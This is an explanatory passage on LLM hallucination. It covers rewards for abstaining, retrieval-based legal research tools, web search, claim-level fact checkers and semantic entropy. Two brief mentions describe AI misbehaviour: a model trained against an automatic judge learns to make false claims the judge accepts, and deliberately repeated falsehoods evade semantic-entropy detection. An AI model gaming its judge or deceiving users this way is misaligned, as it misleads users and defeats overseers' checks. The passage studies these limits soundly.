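The way a reward combines claims affects how much the model writes. Suppose a model could include six claims in an answer, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, an answer with one of these claims gets the same average reward as an answer with all six, so the reward does not discourage a one-sentence reply.

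A reward that adds one point for each true claim and subtracts L points for each false one avoids this, and the earlier formula then applies to each claim separately. All ten claims are worth including at L = 1, but only the six safe ones are at L = 3. Raising L from 1 to 3 changes the average answer from 8.1 true claims and 1.9 false ones to 5.7 true and 0.3 false. A cautious long answer leaves out detail, which readers are less likely to notice than a refusal.

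Such a reward also needs an automatic judge to check every claim, and training amplifies the judge's mistakes. The model will learn to make whatever claims the judge tends to accept, including false ones.

### What developers have said

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking has no numbers attached, so it doesn't imply any particular confidence threshold for answering. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of using a net score, and Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure.

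These scoring choices don't show which rewards the companies use in training. A three-outcome reward could explain why Google's leading models now guess so rarely on AA-Omniscience, but so could supervised examples of "I don't know" or a confidence check added after training. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Whether low error rates are bought with refusals

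A model could get a low error rate by declining nearly every question, but none in the first round of AA-Omniscience came close to doing so. Jackson and colleagues report that the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next lowest attempted 65%.

A model that declines questions at random loses right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If training teaches a model to decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong, the model should keep many more right answers for the same fall in errors. For comparison, the last column below gives the share of right answers that would remain if random declining had produced that fall.

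| Change | Right | Wrong | Right if declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 24% → 22% | 75% → 26% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with two-answer check, SimpleQA | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with three-outcome reward | 32% → 31% | 53% → 21% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with three-outcome reward | 23% → 19% | 61% → 13% | 5% |

All four models kept far more correct answers than they would have if they had declined questions at random. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a different model from o4-mini, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. The Llama and Qwen figures compare the same model before and after training.

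Another way to test the objection is to make a cautious model guess. When Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. They then told it that only right answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure. It answered almost everything, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction, so the older model's earlier lead in accuracy had come from guessing.

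Even so, GPT-5-mini was right on only 43% of the questions it answered without the instruction to guess. A user who wanted answers only when they were more likely right than wrong would have preferred it to decline more often.

The objection does hold for some methods. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to training questions it failed. Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions, then tested it on grade-school math problems. The model had solved 83.0% of these problems before the training. Afterward it declined 91.3%, solved 2.4% and got 6.4% wrong. If the original model had declined at random until it made equally few errors, it would still have solved about 33%. Part of the drop came from lost skill, since fine-tuning on the ordinary answers alone had cut the share solved to 16.3%. With the three-outcome reward, the model declined 2.7% of the same problems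 and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

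## Using outside sources to prevent and catch false statements

Retrieval can often supply the answer when a model would otherwise have to guess or decline. A program finds documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. After the model has answered, a checker can also compare its claims with outside documents.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Suppose a user asks what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. Without documents, the model has to recall the year from training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes how a legal research tool handles such a question with retrieval. The program converts the question into a search query, often a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares the query with a database of documents, picks the closest matches and adds those passages to the question.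 The model then writes an answer with links to its sources.

Each step can go wrong, and Magesh and colleagues found examples in products that lawyers were paying for. The search, for instance, may find nothing relevant. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case by another judge, probably because one of the parties was called William Luther.

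A source can also be out of date. Lexis+ AI used a real, still-valid case to answer a question about abortion law, but the passage it relied on described an older ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

A model may misread even the right source. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

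A citation may not support the sentence it follows, even when the source exists. For example, Lexis+ AI explained the "equity clean-up" doctrine and gave a working link to a real case, but the case was about the unrelated "clean hands" doctrine.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Legal publishers had marketed retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested that promise on 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on particular jurisdictions or recent changes, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly before the test, so it could not select questions based on the errors they produced.

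Lawyers and researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. On a sample of 48 answers, an independent scorer agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
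|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of all questions as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But when the Westlaw and Practical Law tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

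The tools also failed at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those in Westlaw's tool. Errors in reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 28% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 61% of those in Westlaw's tool. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool, which often found the right case but reported the opposite of what it said.

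Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected to an early version of the study. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the company said the team had used Ask Practical Law AI for research it was not designed for, and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The objection was fair about Practical Law, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, but Thomson Reuters had denied the team access to the Westlaw tool three times. When the company later allowed a test, the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

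These figures are now mainly of historical interest because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to describe older products. The closest later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), in which lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 legal research questions. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of the sources they cited.

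That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the products in the Stanford study improved. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, and Vals AI let companies withdraw their products before publication, which favors good results. The accuracy score also gives partial credit, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. Lawyers still have problems with such tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author had admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

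### The same models with and without web search

The models in general chatbots now decide whether to search the web. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, measured how much searching helps. The current version of the study reports tests from August 2026. Four models answered 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, with and without search. They also answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who now holds an office. On the second set, Kale compared the models' own search tools with a simple procedure that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

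| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, fixed Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Search raised accuracy on older facts for every model, at an average cost of about one cent per question, but it also introduced some errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the older questions. Search corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong, while another 143 answers stayed wrong.

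On questions about facts that had changed, the fixed procedure did about 20 points better than the models' own searches, partly because the models didn't always search. GPT-5 didn't search on about 8% of these questions, and it got all of those wrong. These errors account for at most 8 points of its 19.5-point gap, so most of the gap must come from worse queries or worse sources. The two methods also used different search engines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the models' choices.

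Two reviewers sorted a sample of the failures by cause. On older facts, badly worded queries caused 50% to 60% of them, depending on the model, while poor sources caused 23% to 40% and misusing good evidence caused only 11% to 17%. Misusing good evidence was a far bigger problem for Westlaw's tool, presumably because a court opinion is much harder to interpret than a web page that names an officeholder. It is also a problem in long answers, where Fan and colleagues found that search fixed invented references much more reliably than unsupported claims.

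Whether a model searches seems to depend partly on wording. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave older, mostly small models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from after their training and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. With search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the news questions rose from 37% to 83%. Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions it searched for, but its accuracy barely changed because it didn't search on the other 152.

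More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". The researchers scored search decisions from −1 to 1, giving credit for a successful search and a penalty for most failures to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a clue but less than 0.6 on those without one. A user who wants current information should therefore say so or tell the model to search.

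Search also narrows the gap between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of 15 models on the FACTS suite's separate sets of questions for memory and search. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 76% on the memory questions and from 60% to 84% on the search questions. GPT-5 mini got 16% right from memory and 68% with search.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

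A checker can also look for evidence after a model has written its answer. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single rating for the whole answer would not be very informative. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a biography into short factual claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. The share was 58% for biographies written by ChatGPT at the time.

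In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the idea to other subjects with a system called SAFE. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. It then sends several queries to Google and decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE agreed with human checkers on 72% of claims and cost less than a twentieth as much. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about a quarter of the 28% of claims where it disagreed with people, and so on at least 7% of all claims.

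To see how this works, take an invented sentence from a biography: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 and disliked the smell of lavender." A checker might split and label it like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies agree | Supported |
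| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 | Her 1903 prize was in physics, and she won the chemistry prize in 1911 | Contradicted |
| Marie Curie disliked the smell of lavender | The search finds nothing either way | Unverifiable |

Two of the four claims are supported, so the score is 50%. FActScore and SAFE label both contradicted and unverifiable claims as "not supported", but a user would want to know the difference, because the date of the prize needs correcting while the remark about lavender might be true.

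The score depends on how the checker splits the sentence. If it had split the third claim into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903", both would be true, so the score would rise to 80% and the checker would miss the error. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for checking search agents' answers, instructs the model to use the smallest set of statements that is enough to verify an answer, with exactly one requirement in each. This discourages needless splitting, but the model still has to recognize that the prize and its year belong together.

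### Errors that repeated answers would not reveal

The main advantage of outside evidence is that it can expose consistent errors. If a model gives 1903 as the year of Curie's chemistry prize in all ten runs, a checker with an encyclopedia can find the mistake from just one of those answers.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) includes an example from banking. A model gives the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25%, and a checker looks up the latest figure and finds 5.00%.

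Retrieval helps only if the source is right. If a model answers from an outdated web page, it may repeat the page's mistake every time, and a checker that finds the same page will approve the answer. Checking against a different source would catch more of these mistakes, but not all of them, because many websites copy from each other.

### What newer checkers cost and where they go wrong

Checking every claim separately is expensive because one answer can contain dozens of claims, and each needs evidence and a verdict. Recent work has mostly tried to reduce this cost without losing accuracy. *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks comments in peer reviews against the scientific paper under review. A language model splits each comment into its premises, and a cheaper model reads the paper and judges them. Jev, a cheap model, was as accurate as GPT-5.5 on the same premises. When GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts,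 the whole process cost 3.1 times as much as having it judge the comment in a single step.

Some inexpensive models can also do the splitting. GPT-5.6 Luna and two other models split comments well enough to match GPT-5.5's judgment of whole comments when another inexpensive model gave the verdicts. This cost 6% to 17% as much as having those same models judge the comments whole. Using weaker models for the splitting lowered AUROC by 2 to 6 points.

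*MedSNIP* (2026) groups related medical claims so that a checker can handle them together. In one test this cut the cost of verification by 54%, but splitting and then grouping the claims took extra calls to a large model, which raised the total cost by 19%. Grouping also keeps together claims that make sense only together, such as a treatment and the condition under which it works.

Splitting a claim into parts can also reduce accuracy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compared splitting with asking a model to judge the whole claim. In the worst case, a method modeled on FActScore was 7.4 points less accurate, and one that forced every claim into six fixed questions (who, what, when, where, why and how) was 27.6 points less accurate. One reason is that these methods accept a claim only if every part passes. If a checker has an independent 95% chance of approving each true part, it will approve a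 true five-part claim only 77% of the time.

The judging model also makes mistakes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers approved compound claims when the evidence covered only part of them, and sometimes accepted outdated evidence. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that a check against retrieved text and a verdict from an AI judge both tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones. The answers came from four models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so this may not apply to larger ones. Anyone using a checker should still test it first on answers like those it will judge.

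### Checking legal citations

Legal citations seem easier to check than other claims, because databases of court decisions exist. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or gave the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases, including obscure ones that are harder to verify.

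To test automatic checkers, the researchers collected 1,300 passages containing 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them with errors. They made most of the errors themselves, by changing case names, page numbers, quotations or descriptions of what a court had decided. AI agents then searched legal databases and the web to find mistakes in the citations.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
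| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 as a search agent | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search | 76.1% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 with search caught the most errors, but nearly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. False alarms would be a bigger problem in real documents, where fewer citations are wrong. Suppose 70 of 1,000 citations contain an error, each flag concerns one citation, and each checker catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of good citations as in the test. GPT-5 would then catch 59 errors and wrongly flag about 370 good citations, while Claude would catch 44 and wrongly flag about 60. A law clerk with limited time might well prefer Claude despite the additional errors it misses.

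The GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed decisions, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers were difficult because many are available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The agent also reached its 30-step limit on 30% of the passages, although these were short. The longest court brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations, while GPT-5 looked further and flagged 25%. A checker should label such a citation unverifiable until it has searched a more complete database. People who represent themselves in court usually cannot search one because they have no subscription.

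## How semantic entropy detects confabulations

Semantic entropy can help detect confabulations even when no one can find an outside source to check an answer against. A program asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A model that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one next time, so large differences are a warning sign.

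Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues changed the formula, tested the method on newer models and extended it from single answers to whole paragraphs.

### Why differences in wording are misleading

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

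entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in units called nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

The simplest way to apply this to a language model is to treat each distinct string of words as a separate outcome. Kuhn and colleagues use two sets of answers to the question "What is the capital of France?" to show the problem with this approach.

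| Probability | Model unsure of the city | Model unsure of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| **Entropy over wording** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Entropy over meaning** | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Both models have the same entropy over wording, although one of them outputs Paris as its answer nine times in ten. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" gives 0.9, which lowers that model's entropy to 0.33.

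Full sentences make the problem worse because they can phrase the same fact in many ways. Long answers also have tiny probabilities, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 then get a combined value of 0.71 (their geometric mean) instead of 0.36. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction and call the entropy calculated from the corrected probabilities of the wordings "naive entropy". They admit that the correction has little theoretical justification, and it does not account for different phrasings of the same fact.

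### How the algorithm works

In the 2024 experiments, the program first had each model answer every question ten times at a temperature of 1. It picked each token from the 50 most likely, or from fewer if fewer were enough to cover 90% of the probability. It also collected one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which the researchers treated as the model's best answer. They graded only that answer and used the other ten to predict whether it was wrong.

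The program then groups the ten answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true too. The test has to go both ways because a vague answer can follow from many precise ones. For example, "a city in Europe" follows from both "Paris" and "Rome", so a one-way test could group it with either.

The entailment test also includes the question with each answer. The word "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to the question about France it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

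A language model makes these judgments. It receives the question and two answers, and outputs "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for this task. For single-sentence answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster and adds it to the cluster it matches. An answer that matches none starts a new cluster. Ten answers that all agree need 9 comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45. Each comparison takes two entailment checks.

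Comparing an answer with a single member of a cluster is enough if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing are slightly imprecise, so this condition can fail, and the clusters may then depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues inspected the output and found that this rarely mattered.

Finally, the program computes a probability for each cluster and takes the entropy:

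P(cluster) = total probability of the sampled answers in the cluster ÷ total probability of all sampled answers

semantic entropy = −Σ P(cluster) × ln P(cluster)

Σ means a sum over all clusters. The division is necessary because length-corrected probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose "Paris" has a corrected probability of 0.6, "It's Paris" 0.5 and "Rome" 0.4. The Paris cluster would total 1.1, which is more than a probability can be. Dividing by the overall total of 1.5 gives 0.73 for Paris and 0.27 for Rome, so the semantic entropy is 0.58.

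The 2023 formula took a plain average of −ln P(cluster), which gave rare meanings as much weight as common ones. If Paris has a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, that average is 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report in a blog post about the *Nature* paper that weighting each cluster by its probability gave much better results.

Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities, and OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's when the team ran its tests. The team therefore also developed a discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers:

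P(cluster) = number of answers in the cluster ÷ number of answers sampled

It performed about as well as the full version in the 2024 experiments.

### A worked example

The weak model from the start of this reference, which gives Canberra a probability of 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%, might answer "Canberra" six times out of ten, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once, in various wordings. The discrete version gives:

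−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Since e^0.90 is about 2.5, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely answers. Other splits of ten answers give these scores:

| Sizes of the clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 |

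The score depends only on the sizes of the clusters, not on which answer is correct. Ten answers of "Sydney" score 0, as do ten answers of "Canberra", the correct answer. Six answers of "Sydney", three of "Canberra" and one of "Melbourne" score 0.90, and swapping the counts for "Sydney" and "Canberra" would not change the score.

Semantic entropy gives one score for the question as a whole. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* suggests that the method could pick out "Rome" among several answers that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. A person could do that by looking at the clusters, but not from the score alone. The score isn't a probability of error, so a developer should choose the cut-off by testing the method on questions with known answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, a program would accept the 9–1 split and flag the 6–3–1 split.

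The score also depends on temperature. The weak model's semantic entropy falls to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and almost nothing would look uncertain at a temperature near zero.

Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a sampling temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsense, and the entailment model classified only 61% of answer pairs correctly, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their version of semantic entropy particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Even so, scores from different temperatures should have separate cut-offs.

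Ten answers can also miss rare meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of them. If a model spread its probability evenly over 100 meanings, the true entropy would be 4.61, but the score from ten answers could not exceed 2.30. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the discrete version with the full version computed from 100 answers. With ten answers, the discrete score was too low on average.

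One correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It uses the Good-Turing estimate, the same reasoning applied earlier to birthdays that appear only once in a training text. In the 6–3–1 example, one of the ten answers has a meaning that appears only once, so about 10% of the probability should belong to meanings that have not appeared. The correction raises the score from 0.90 to 1.06.

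McCabe and colleagues developed a variant that came closer to the 100-answer value for all five models and four question sets they tested. The bias matters less to a developer who only wants to rank questions from safe to risky, because it lowers the scores of most uncertain questions.

### The 2023 tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open-weight base models, in sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the model answered from memory, and CoQA, which asks about a passage the model can read.

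| Questions | Accuracy | Meanings per ten answers, when right | When wrong | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, entropy over wording | AUROC, number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 82% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The model's answers had about twice as many distinct meanings on trivia questions that it got wrong, which supports the basic idea. On TriviaQA, counting the meanings worked almost as well as computing the entropy.

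Semantic entropy beat entropy computed over wording by only two or three points. Short answers probably explain part of this small gap, since there are few ways to phrase a name. The team also later found errors in how its code handled tokens, which, according to Farquhar and colleagues, had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

To check the clustering, Kuhn and colleagues hand-labeled 300 examples each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The entailment model's labels matched theirs on 93% of the TriviaQA examples and about 95% of the CoQA examples.

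### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) developed one such method, P(True), at Anthropic and described it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. It became one of the main alternatives to semantic entropy.

The model answers a question several times. A second prompt repeats the question, lists these answers as brainstormed ideas, and presents one of them as a possible answer. The model then has to choose whether the possible answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True".

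In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The list of answers contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. Seeing the alternatives helps because the model can compare Monroe with Jefferson. Showing the alternatives improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs.

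P(True) improved with model size, up to the largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters. It also needed solved examples in the prompt. Without them, the probability usually stayed close to 50%, whatever the answer. Models judged their own answers less accurately than answers written by people. One likely reason is that the wrong answers a model generates are ones it rates as plausible.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on other trivia questions, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Farquhar and colleagues also compared semantic entropy with a simpler classifier based on this idea. The classifier takes the model's final hidden state as input and is trained on questions with known answers.

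### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five collections:

- TriviaQA covers trivia.
- SQuAD covers general knowledge, based on Wikipedia passages.
- BioASQ covers the life sciences.
- NQ-Open consists of real Google searches.
- SVAMP consists of elementary math problems in words.

The researchers withheld the passages that come with some of these questions, because models that could read them made too few errors to study. Each model had to answer in one short sentence. GPT-4 then graded the low-temperature answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

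The team tested six open-weight models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. (The University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* wrongly lists GPT-4 as one of the six.) These are the averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set:

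| Detector | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers and their probabilities | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten answers and up to 20 solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Ten answers and their probabilities | 0.691 |
| Supervised classifier | Hidden states and 400 training questions per set | 0.687 |

Out of 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, semantic entropy gave the right answer the higher entropy in 21, compared with about 31 for naive entropy. Scientific American describes the gain as about 10 percent more accuracy, but it is a gain of about 10 points of AUROC. The change in accuracy depends on how many answers a user is willing to reject.

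Naive entropy was calculated from the same ten answers, so the ten-point gain comes from grouping them by meaning. The gain was larger than in 2023, probably because the models now wrote full sentences. In one example, Llama 2 gave three differently worded answers that all placed refineries and power plants in the industrial sector of construction, and only naive entropy flagged the question.

In another, the model described three different functions for a protein called STARD10, and both measures flagged it.

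Semantic entropy also performed consistently, with AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The supervised classifier performed worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, which is a practical advantage because developers rarely know in advance what users will ask.

P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might catch up with semantic entropy in very capable models, at least on familiar subjects. They also concluded that models contain more information about the limits of their knowledge than they output when asked. Some of that information is in the variation between their answers.

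### From single answers to paragraphs

A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs about the same person rarely make the same ones. Generating each sentence again does not solve this. The new sentence might be about the person's family when the original was about a career, and the difference would look like uncertainty even if both were true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions:

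1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the specific facts in it.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It also sees the part of the paragraph that comes before the claim.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of four answers: the three new ones and the original claim.
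5. It averages the six results to get a score for the claim.

Suppose a biography states that a woman studied in Seville. Asked where she studied, the model answers "Seville", "Madrid" and "Seville". Counting the original claim, there are three answers for Seville and one for Madrid, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.56, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four answers.

If the other five questions were about something else in the sentence and all scored 0, the average would be only 0.09, and the program might miss the problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that poorly aimed questions were the main source of errors in this version.

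They also relaxed the rule for matching answers, because the small entailment model that worked best here missed some true matches. Two answers now counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. GPT-4 often declined to answer, which the open-weight models rarely did, so the program gave a question the highest score if more than half of its answers included wording such as "unknown" or "not available". A model that asserts a fact and then can't answer a question about it therefore counts as very uncertain.

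For the test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims. The researchers checked the claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than P(True) and than simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Once the program had removed the riskiest 20% of claims, however, P(True) was slightly better at identifying errors among the rest.

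This is a small test. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a margin of error of about 9 points even if the claims were independent, and claims about the same person probably aren't. The method also takes a lot of computation for long texts. Checking one biography, a paragraph of about 440 characters containing about seven claims, required generating nearly 130 new answers.

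### Errors that repeat

The method's most important limit is that its formula gives consistent errors a score close to 0, whether they come from false facts or faulty reasoning. Falsehoods that a model repeats deliberately also score close to 0, and both the 2023 and 2024 papers exclude deception from what the method can detect. In the University of Oxford announcement, Farquhar called confident and systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

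Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if 15 further answers, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all meant the same as the model's wrong answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on all other errors.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. This happens because consistent errors nearly always get the lowest possible score, 0, while some right answers vary and score higher. If all the errors and 80% of the right answers score 0, those right answers tie with the errors, and each tie counts as half. The other 20% score higher than the errors and count as zero, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

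The 2024 average AUROC of 0.790 covers both confabulations and consistent errors, because the researchers counted every wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. If a fifth of the errors were consistent and had an AUROC of 0.45, the AUROC for the rest would have to be about 0.875 to produce that average. This argument is sound, but 0.790 is still the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid false answers of every kind.

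Whether an error counts as consistent depends partly on the temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, it has an 83% chance of giving the wrong answer 15 times in a row. At a temperature of 1, the chance is 21%. Sampling at a higher temperature could expose some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as consistent, though not those where the model gives the right answer almost no probability.

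### Mistakes in grouping the answers

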